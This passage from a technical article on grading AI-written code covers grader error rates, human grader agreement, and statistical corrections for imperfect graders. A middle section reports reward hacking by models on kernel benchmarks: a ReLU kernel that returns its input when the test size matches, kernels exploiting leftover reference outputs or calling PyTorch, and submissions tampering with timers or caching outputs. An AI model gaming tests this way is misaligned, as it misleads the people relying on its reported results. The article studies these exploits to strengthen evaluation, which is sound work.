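The team read a sample of errors from all eight graders. In a third of the false rejections, the grader flagged statements that weren't in the function or reported features as missing when they were there. In another 19%, it misinterpreted the code.

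Crupi and colleagues also conclude that models underrate code written by people. They measure this as the share of functions the grader accepts minus the share that are correct. This measure could not be above zero for the human-written functions, which were all correct, but it could easily be positive for model-written code, much of which was wrong. A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions and 28% of all correct Java functions, which still supports the conclusion. However, people had solved every task, including tasks the models failed, so the human-written functions may have been harder to grade.

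Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found much stronger over-rejection. They took more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models, again without a reference, whether each program met its written requirement. They asked for only a verdict in one prompt, a verdict and an explanation in another, and a verdict, an explanation and a fix in a third.

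When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and accepted 2.4% of the buggy ones. When it also had to explain its verdicts and fix the code, it rejected 73.2% of the correct programs and accepted none of the buggy ones. Mistral Small, however, became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdicts.

In nearly half of the false rejections with explanations, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. For the shop's query, an example would be rejecting the reference program because it treats "Ana" and "ana" as two customers, even though the owner never mentioned capitalization.

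These results assume that the "correct" programs were correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, checked this assumption and repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them, so any program that loaded passed. Farrag ran the programs on the strongest public tests and removed those whose labels were wrong or could not be confirmed, which produced the audited labels. A later search for counterexamples found defects in 79 programs that remained after the audit, and correcting for these produced the adjudicated labels.

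| Graders and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones under the same scoring. Differences in settings may explain part of this. The labels mattered just as much, because many rejections counted as false were correct. In 82 cases, a model's fix and the program labeled correct gave different outputs on some new input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Among those 64, the fix's output matched the requirement in 57 and the original program's output matched it in two.

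The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. This has the same bias as auditing only a model's failures.

Even after these corrections, the newer models are more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a buggy one. With the verdict-only prompt, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of buggy ones. Asking for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections by 2.2 points, instead of the original 18.8. The share of rejections that are false depends on how much of the code is buggy. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about a third of the rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt would be false.

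Letting a grader run code doesn't guarantee fewer false rejections. Farrag also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, on the HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). In nearly all the runs where it used commands, it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which could not show whether the original worked.

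### How far people agree when they grade code

All these error rates depend on a standard that people set, and people don't always agree. For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues paid 28 computer science students to grade first-year Java assignments. The students worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments with the same rubric.

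The researchers measured agreement among the graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Values below 0.667 are commonly considered too unreliable for even tentative conclusions. The average alpha was 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. Individual graders were also inconsistent. Each received one assignment twice without being told, and of the 22 who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

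This is close to a worst case because most of the students had never graded before, the assignment was open-ended (build a simulation of predators and prey), and they had to choose among many letter grades. Most of the grades were also high, which tends to lower alpha. People agree far more when the question is narrow. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, three people matched the majority verdict on short trivia answers 98.5% of the time. The two engineers in the PowerCodeBench audit agreed on 94% of the programs they judged.

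Specific written criteria seem to help graders agree. Crupi and colleagues had people rate summaries of code from 1 to 5, with a description of what each score meant. Agreement (alpha) on how well the summary covered the code was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, compared with about 0.2 in an older data set. That data set used different summaries and 226 different raters, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies, which found that rubrics can make grading more reliable when they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training.

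Double marking, in which two people grade the same work, catches individual slips. The second grader should not see the first grader's verdict, or their agreement may only mean that the second followed the first. Messer and colleagues describe an engineering course that combined blind double marking, group discussion and two practice assignments that every tutor graded. Differences between tutors were small, but because the course used these measures together, it is impossible to say which helped most.

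The rule for combining two graders' verdicts can itself bias the result toward accepting or rejecting programs. Suppose each grader accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both graders must accept | 4% | 19% |
| A third grader settles disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

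Two lenient graders form a strict pair if a program passes only when both accept it. Adding a third grader and taking the majority vote reduces both false accepts and false rejects. Neither rule helps if the graders make the same mistakes.

### What determines the direction of error

Graders tend to miss faults in work that looks finished. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that grade computer-use tasks and found three false acceptances for every false rejection. In about two-thirds of all errors, the model accepted incomplete work. An extra bracket in otherwise sensible code is similarly easy to miss.

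Graders can also reject correct code because it is written in an unexpected form. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

Asking a grader for a fix encourages it to find something to fix, and this raised false rejections in both the original experiment and the replication. Telling a model to be strict or lenient may have much less effect. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave small models such instructions for grading maths, science and general reasoning, and the accuracy of the best graders changed by at most 0.55%. However, false acceptances could have replaced false rejections, or the reverse, with little change in accuracy.

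Worked examples can have a larger effect. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where models grade code that edits charts, four examples raised Gemini-3-Pro's rejection rate for faulty candidates from 64.0% to 84.3%. They did not help LLaVA-Critic-R1, a weaker grader. A higher rejection rate is an improvement only if the grader doesn't also start rejecting correct charts.

Graders can be too lenient or too strict whether or not they are given a reference. Fetanat's grader and most of Thakur and colleagues' graders were given one and were lenient, while the graders in Jin and Chen's study and in the replication had none and were mostly strict. But JudgeLM and the model grader in *LMR-BENCH* were strict with a reference, and GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java without one. These studies also differ in their models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reference.

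Whether a grader accepts too much or too little therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the candidate programs, and an error rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. Before relying on a grader, it makes sense to test it on programs like those it will grade, some known to be correct and some known to be wrong, and to measure both error rates. Fetanat's bracket test is easy to add, because every acceptance is a mistake.

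## Programs fitted to the test instead of the task

Many of the false acceptances described so far, such as the row counter's, happened by chance. Other programs pass because they rely on a peculiarity of the test data or benefit from a fault in the grading software. Passing in this way is almost no evidence that a program would work on other data.

### Why the sample stops being evidence

Testing a program is like polling voters. Suppose a program is wrong on a share *q* of the permitted inputs and a tester draws *n* inputs at random. The chance that the program passes every test is

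(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 10% and *n* = 50, this is 0.5%, so 50 passes make an error rate of 10% hard to believe.

The formula assumes that the program doesn't depend on which inputs the tester draws. A program that stores the right answers to the 50 test inputs and returns zero for everything else breaks this assumption. It is certain to pass the test but fails on almost all other inputs. Fixed 3 in the shop example is the smallest such program, with one stored answer.

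Testing a program on inputs generated after it was finished can expose stored answers to earlier tests. It won't reveal that the program relies on a feature shared by the old and new inputs. If all the inputs are positive numbers, even a thousand new ones won't show how the program handles negative numbers.

Selection can have the same effect even if the model has no information about the test. A benchmark that keeps the fastest of several passing programs favours those that skip required work, if the test data don't expose the omission.

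### KernelBench and the 374-fold speedup

KernelBench tests whether a model can write a GPU kernel that returns the same output as a short PyTorch program but runs faster. Its 250 problems are 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. A kernel's speedup is PyTorch's time divided by its own. The benchmark compares the two outputs on only a few random inputs. The prompt includes the code that generates those inputs, which shows the size of the data and the range of the values.

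One KernelBench problem is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3]. The test inputs for this problem all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU program that checked whether the input table had exactly the size used in the test. If it did, the program returned the input unchanged. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the study.

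Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate. The same program also contains a proper ReLU, so an accident is unlikely, though the program is wrong whatever the motive. Because of the proper ReLU, tests on tables of other sizes would not have revealed the error.

### What the hidden tests changed

The team added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by a fixed number. A kernel has to pass on all four versions.

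| Inputs | Faults they can expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors that grow with larger values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors close to zero, such as division by a tiny number |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that works only for positive numbers |

The negated inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The other versions of the inputs also catch ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. It passed on the original inputs but was off by up to 0.236 on the tripled inputs. Nothing suggests that the model had fitted this kernel to the test.

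For 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. Of these 35 problems, 26 were single operations. The 14% includes unintentional mistakes, and the figure for a typical single model would be lower.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected the timing. Recent NVIDIA chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch uses them for 32-bit numbers only if the user turns on a setting called TF32, which slightly reduces precision. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with the setting off. A kernel that used these circuits therefore looked fast, even though a user could have got the same speedup by adding one line to the PyTorch program. Such a kernel can be correct, so testing it on hidden inputs would not reveal the problem.

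With hidden tests and a fairer baseline, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On chains of operations, the baseline lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85.

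The study doesn't split the overall drop between the hidden tests and the fairer baseline, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The hidden tests affected only two problems on complete networks, so their effect there was probably small. If so, they alone would have lowered the overall average from 1.43 to about 1.3, and the fairer baseline accounts for the rest. The slow baseline therefore distorted the average more than the fitted programs did, although fitted programs enormously distorted some individual results.

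GPT-5.5 still solved 98.4% of the problems under the stricter tests. It had five attempts at each problem, and the benchmark used the fastest correct attempt, so a slower kernel could replace a shortcut that failed. The seven models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Telling a specialisation from a shortcut

The hidden tests vary the data's values but not its shape, or dimensions. Zhang and colleagues kept the shape fixed because good GPU code often depends on knowing it. One GPT-5.5 kernel has a loop that always runs 64 times, once for each channel. Fixing the number lets the compiler write out all 64 steps in advance and keep intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and an engineer might well have written it the same way.

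A program should be right for every input that the task permits. The shop's reference program is also specialised, to the year 2025, but that is fine because the query names the year. `SELECT 3` hard-codes the answer for one particular table, and the query doesn't say that the table will never change.

Benchmarks rarely state which inputs a program must handle. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes that every kernel come with a written statement of the permitted shapes, number formats and value ranges. For ReLU, the 64-step approach would be acceptable if the statement fixed the shape and allowed any finite number. Returning the input unchanged would be a legitimate optimisation only if the statement guaranteed that no input was negative.

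Fixing the shape suits someone who needs a kernel for one neural network, where the dimensions stay the same and the values change on every run, but it suits a general library less well. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) argue in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that tests should vary the dimensions as well as the values. A specialised kernel can also fail without an error message. With 128 channels, the 64-step kernel would skip half of them, so a safer version would reject any shape it can't handle.

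Some cases are hard to classify even after reading the code. One problem asks for running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. With test values between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A GPT-5.5 kernel stops at that point and leaves the rest of the row as zeros, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues count it as a genuine hack. But zero times any finite number is zero, so stopping early gives the same answer as continuing to multiply one number at a time, although the output can be wrong if a later entry is infinite or "not a number". For ordinary data, mainly the speedup is fitted to the test, because stopping early saves no time on a row that never reaches zero.

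In three other problems, the reference itself was flawed. One of them shifts groups of numbers so that their mean is zero and then computes the mean, so the answer is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros and recorded speedups of 34 to 235 times on the three. Its programs were semantically equivalent to the references, so the study reasonably removed the problems instead of marking the answers wrong.

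### Leftover answers and stored outputs

A program can also pass without using the test data if the right answer reaches its output in another way. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in KernelBench's grading software, found while training a model to write kernels. The software ran the candidate immediately after the reference, and the candidate's output could occupy memory that still held the reference output. A kernel that filled in only part of its output could pass because the rest already held correct values. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists kernels that did nothing and passed in this way.

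Baronio and colleagues fixed the fault by running the candidate before the reference. New test inputs would not have helped, because the values the reference leaves behind are correct for whatever input it has just processed.

They also found models calling the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. That output is right on every input, so no comparison of outputs can detect the evasion. The habit was frequent in a small model that could rarely write a working kernel, and the training method helps explain why. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, its adjusted score is

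(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

If half the attempts earned the same reward, each of those would get an adjusted score of 1. A lone cheating program on a hard problem is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly as an honest program on a problem of medium difficulty.

The largest count of such behaviour comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents optimise kernels for 235 problems and rejected 589 of their submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation. The most common reason, with 259 rejections, was computing at lower precision than specified and converting the result back. Another 134 submissions tampered with the timing functions, and 100 hid work from the timer. In 67, the program stored the correct output during the correctness check and returned that copy during the timed run.

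The 14.5% depends on the evaluators' rule about precision. They allow lower precision on some problems if the result stays within tight tolerances, and a different rule would change the largest category. Without that category, the share is about 8%. The count also includes only what the checks detected, and the study doesn't report how many of the rejections were mistaken.

### What each defence misses

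The main defences are hidden inputs, keeping the answer key out of the candidate's reach, and reading the code. They work on different faults.

| Fault | Hidden inputs | Answer key out of reach | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU that returns its input | Catch it if some are negative | No effect | Can catch it |
| Leftover reference output | No effect | Prevents it | Can reveal missing work |
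| Calling the PyTorch code | No effect | No effect if PyTorch is available | Can catch it |
| Wrong result only for one rare input | Almost always miss it | No effect | Can catch it if the code is clear |

Hidden inputs stay useful only while they are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues' four versions are fixed and public, so a later model could fit its code to all of them. They also warn that a model told which hidden test its code failed, and given another attempt, could adjust the code to pass that test without fixing the bug. Generating new kinds of input for each program would make such fitting harder but would take more resources.

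Varying the test inputs doesn't catch everything either. Martínez and Sorensen point out that it is easy to write a kernel that works normally except when a particular value appears in its input. If that happens on one input in four billion, a thousand random tests have about one chance in four million of finding it. Hiding the test values also doesn't help when the tolerance is too loose, so an array of zeros should still pass all four versions of the softmax problem.

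Evaluators can run the candidate in a separate process and control the measurements themselves, so that the candidate can't access the reference output. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures speed and accuracy in processes that the generated kernel can't reach, while the kernel runs inside a real AI system. *CANN Bench* (2026) accepts a result only once the output exists in full and has the expected structure. These measures prevent tampering and copying, but they don't prevent the ReLU shortcut, which doesn't need the reference output.

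Simple rules can check code with little computation, but they detect only known patterns. The two faulty softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found passed an automatic check for calls to existing libraries because they made no such calls. Nobody was training the model to raise its score at the time. Rules can also reject legitimate code. Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to any program containing a common error-handling command, because models had used it to fall back on PyTorch.

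Language models can look for less obvious faults. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both corrections. Both models flagged the same six. The team reviewed these and judged two to be legitimate specialisations, including the 64-step loop, and four to be hacks, including the running product. Another of the four multiplied each row of a table by the wrong number. It passed because the required output is only an average over about a billion random entries, and the error hardly changes that average. Varying the inputs in four ways had not exposed the error, which looks as much like an ordinary bug as an exploit.

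More than four wrong programs probably remained. Claude alone flagged another eight kernels, which the study describes as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over unusual inputs such as missing values. Reading also fails when the code is unreadable, and Lin and colleagues received some submissions with compiled machine code embedded in them.

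For the four hacks, the team removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts and generated new kernels, none of which repeated the fault. This is encouraging, but the study reports no new attempts with the original prompts, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The revised prompts also omit the dimensions a model needs to specialise a kernel legitimately.

Comparing a program's running time with the limits of the hardware can catch extreme cases without anyone reading the code. The ReLU problem has about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading and writing them once moves 12.9 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 can move at most 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes at least about 3.8 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab measured 6.97 milliseconds for PyTorch on an H100, so a proper kernel could be at most 1.8 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues used a newer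 chip, but the ratio should be similar, and a proper kernel clearly could not reach a speedup of 374. The check misses shortcuts with believable speedups, and it would wrongly flag the three problems whose answer really is always zero.

Formal proof is the strongest check because it covers every permitted input. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels with machine-checked proofs for all 100 single-operation problems. The proofs guarantee the exact result for 14 problems, but for the other 86 they show only that the method is mathematically correct and do not bound the rounding error. A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification, which an agent can make too weak. Early in the project, the agents repeatedly submitted wrappers around the PyTorch reference, so a person still had to review what they had proved.

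Veit would also require every contract to include a known wrong program that passes basic tests but fails the full ones. The ReLU shortcut would work well because it passes on KernelBench's original inputs but fails on the negated ones.

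## Estimating true success from an imperfect grader

Because graders make mistakes, the share of answers they accept usually differs from the share that is right. Medical screening tests have the same problem, since they miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. Researchers now apply it to language model graders, and it suits any grader that gives a yes-or-no verdict.

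### The correction formula

The adjustment requires the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A lenient grader has higher sensitivity than specificity.

Let θ be the true share of queries answered. The accepted answers include the right ones that the grader recognised and the wrong ones that it missed, so

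observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose Model A answers 3,300 queries and the grader accepts 70% of its answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Then the estimated true success rate is θ = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%.

| Model A | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
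| Right answers | 2,090 | 110 | 2,200 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | 880 | 1,100 |
| Total | 2,310 | 990 | 3,300 |

The raw score is too high here, but the same grader would give a very strong model too low a score. If a model answers 90% of the queries correctly, the grader accepts 0.95 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 87.5% of its answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the bias changes direction when the true success rate θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 80% for this grader.

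The formula gives a wrong estimate if an error rate has the wrong denominator. The 220 false acceptances are 20% of Model A's wrong answers but 9.5% of its accepted answers, and researchers call both kinds of rate the "false-positive rate". *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 1.85%, or 4 wrong patches among the 216 that passed the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that an average of 8.27% of wrong programs passed. Only a rate like this one, measured over wrong programs, can be subtracted from 1 to give the specificity. Using 9.5% instead of 20% for Model A would produce an estimate of 70.8%, which is worse than no correction.

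*KernelAudit* (2026), a study of validators for model-written GPU kernels, reports counts that can be used to calculate both sensitivity and specificity. On five collections of kernels, the validators accepted between 43.2% and 80.5% of the 338 kernels that failed the audit, and rejected between 9 and 21 of the 163 that passed. Their specificity was therefore between about 20% and 57%, and their sensitivity between about 87% and 94%.

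### Two models with the same score

Model B also scores 70% on the 3,300 queries, but its mistakes are harder to spot. Model A's wrong programs often crash, while Model B's tend to resemble the row counter in the shop example. The grader's sensitivity is still 0.95, but its specificity for Model B is only 0.60. This gives θ = 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%.

| Model B | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
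| Right answers | 1,710 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,310 | 990 | 3,300 |

About 26% of Model B's accepted answers are wrong. Using Model A's rates for both models would give 66.7% for each, 12 points too high for Model B. Averaging the two specificities would give 61.5% for each, which is wrong for both.

Gaps like this occur in practice. In the EvalPlus results, the specificity of HumanEval's original tests was about 49% for GPT-4 and 93% for StarCoder.

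*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them worse. Mistral Large graded the reasoning of two small models on multiple-choice biology questions, with the final answers removed. It accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler measured Mistral's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a researcher might do to save on expert labels.

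| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was actually 5 points ahead, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Measuring Gemma's own rates did not help, because the grader barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The resulting interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

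Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ. A difference is a good reason not to share a correction between models, but sharing one can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On maths questions, the values were statistically compatible, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were practically tied.

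### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Experts can measure both rates by judging a sample of the answers.

1. Divide the answers into accepted and rejected, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Mix the samples and hide the verdicts and the models' names.
3. Have the experts judge every answer by the same method.
4. Scale the results up to the size of each group.

The third step matters because experts who test accepted answers thoroughly but only skim rejected ones can distort both rates. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

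Suppose the experts judge 100 of Model A's accepted answers and 100 of its rejected ones.

| Group | Answers | Right in the sample of 100 | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,310 | 90 | 2,079 | 231 |
| Rejected | 990 | 11 | 109 | 881 |

The estimated sensitivity is 2,079 / 2,188 (95%), and the estimated specificity is 881 / 1,112 (79%). Without the fourth step, they would be 90 / 101 (89%) and 89 / 99 (90%), because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the total. The formula would then give a true rate of 76%.

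The scaled table already contains the estimate of Model A's true rate (2,188 / 3,300, or 66.3%), so the formula adds nothing in this case. The formula is useful for applying the rates to answers that no expert has judged.

Checking only the rejected answers has the same bias as auditing references only where a model failed. It would restore the 110 right answers that were rejected but miss all 220 false acceptances, raising the score to 73.3%, further from the true 66.7%. Checking only the accepted answers would show that at least 63.3% of all the answers are right, but would miss the 110 right answers that were rejected. Wu and colleagues sampled both groups for PowerCodeBench and found that 8 of 100 rejected outputs were right answers in the wrong form.

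Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan seems to detect 91% of the disease. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to all the patients in that group lowers this to 57%.

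The scaled figure is imprecise, however, because it depends on just five cases of disease among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. With two cases it would be 77%, and with one, 87%. A grader's estimated sensitivity is equally imprecise if the experts find only a few right answers among the rejections. The estimate of the true rate changes less. In Model A's audit, one more right answer in the sample of rejections would raise it by only 0.3 points.

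Experts may also be unable to settle some cases. *KernelAudit* counts inconclusive results first as passes and then as failures, which gives an upper and a lower bound. If five of Model A's sampled acceptances were unclear, the bounds would be 3.5 points apart.

### Intervals for a corrected score

An expert sample of 200 leaves a lot of uncertainty. Let *A* be the share of answers accepted (0.70), *u* the share of sampled acceptances that are right (0.90), and *v* the share of sampled rejections that are right (0.11). The variance of the estimated true rate is approximately

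*A*² · *u*(1 − *u*)/100 + (1 − *A*)² · *v*(1 − *v*)/100 + *A*(1 − *A*)(*u* − *v*)²/3,300

= 0.000441 + 0.000088 + 0.000040 = 0.000569

The square root of the variance is 2.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. Model A's true rate is therefore probably between 61.6% and 71.0%. The experts' two samples account for 93% of the variance, so running the grader on thousands more queries would hardly narrow the interval.

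An interval based only on the raw score would be much narrower, from 68.4% to 71.6%, but it would miss the true 66.7%.

If the experts' labels come from a separate set of *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong answers, Lee and colleagues use a different variance. With *p* for the observed score, *N* for the number of graded queries, *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity, and leaving out their adjustments for small samples, it is

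[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² · *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² · *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The next table compares three ways to use 200 expert labels for each model.

| Use of the 200 labels | Margin for Model A | Margin for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 200 random answers and ignore the grader | ±6.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| Measure the rates on a separate set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, then apply the formula | ±5.6 points | ±9.4 points |
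| Audit 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers | ±4.7 points | ±6.3 points |

For Model B, applying the formula with separately measured rates gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader is more precise than experts alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

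The correction magnifies errors in the observed score when its denominator is small. The denominator equals *c* in Thakur and colleagues' model of graders. It is zero for a grader that grades by coin toss, which makes the correction impossible. With GPT-4-turbo's *c* of 0.11 on Python functions, an error of one point in the observed score would become an error of nine points in the estimate.

An estimated true rate below 0% or above 100% is another sign that the rates assumed for the grader may be wrong. With Model A's rates, an observed score of 15% gives a true rate of −6.7%, because this grader should accept 20% of the answers even if all of them are wrong. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for the formula, notes that such results are inconsistent with the assumed rates. An estimate slightly outside the possible range can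 also be due to chance.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by a small number. In its simplest form, experts judge a random sample of the graded answers. The researcher calculates how much the grader's acceptance rate on that sample exceeds the experts' rate, then subtracts the difference from the grader's score on all answers. If the grader accepts 140 of 200 sampled answers and the experts accept 133, the difference is 3.5 percentage points, so an overall score of 70% becomes 66.5%. A tuned version, PPI++, relies less on the grader when its verdicts are less informative.

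*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons, or fewer than 50 votes per pair of models. The 90% intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is as precise in large samples as the method used in the audit of Model A, which estimates the share of right answers within each verdict group and weights the shares by group size.

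Someone choosing a model may need a pass mark instead of an interval. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that sets one. Suppose a company requires a model to be right at least 75% of the time. With Model A's rates, a model at exactly 75% would score 76.3%. If the company has 10,000 verdicts but has measured the rates on only 75 right and 25 wrong answers, the test sets the pass mark at 80.8% to limit the risk of approving a model below 75% to about 5%. If the company knew the rates exactly, the pass mark would be 77.0%.

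### When to measure the rates again

Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan and Gladen's formula still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a stronger model has a true success rate of 90% and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity as it did for Model A, so the model scores 87.5%. The formula gives 90%, but subtracting Model A's excess of 3.3 points gives 84.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula partly for this reason. However, Fiedler's biology result shows that it is risky to assume sensitivity and specificity stay the same across models, so a new model needs at least a small audit of its own.

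The rates also change with the queries. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* found 81 programming problems, in a sample of 300, on which more than 5% of wrong programs passed. Generated tests reduced that number to 27, but on many problems they also rejected programs known to be correct. Adding tests can therefore raise specificity and lower sensitivity. For a changing mix of queries, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each kind of answer, such as short or long, and then combining the corrected results.

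Changing a model grader's prompt can also change its rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only how many worked examples in the prompt were labeled "Yes". A surplus of "Yes" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal surplus of "No" examples left the grader's verdicts close to the human ones. The number of attempts also matters, because a specificity measured on single answers is too high for pass@k.

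### When the experts are wrong too

The correction estimates the success rate the experts would report if they judged every answer. Random mistakes by the experts make the grader seem worse than it is. If they misjudge 5% of Model A's answers, the grader's measured specificity falls from 80% to 73%, and the estimated true rate falls from 66.7% to 65.0%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine and corrects for it by measuring how well several experts agree.

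Mistakes the experts share with the grader are more serious, because they make the grader seem better than it is. For example, an expert who relies on a shop reference without `DISTINCT` accepts the row counter, just as the comparator does. If the experts always follow the reference and the comparator makes no errors of its own, the experts confirm every verdict. Both rates are then estimated at 100%, and the formula returns the raw score, however many references are wrong. A larger expert sample narrows the interval but does not correct this error.

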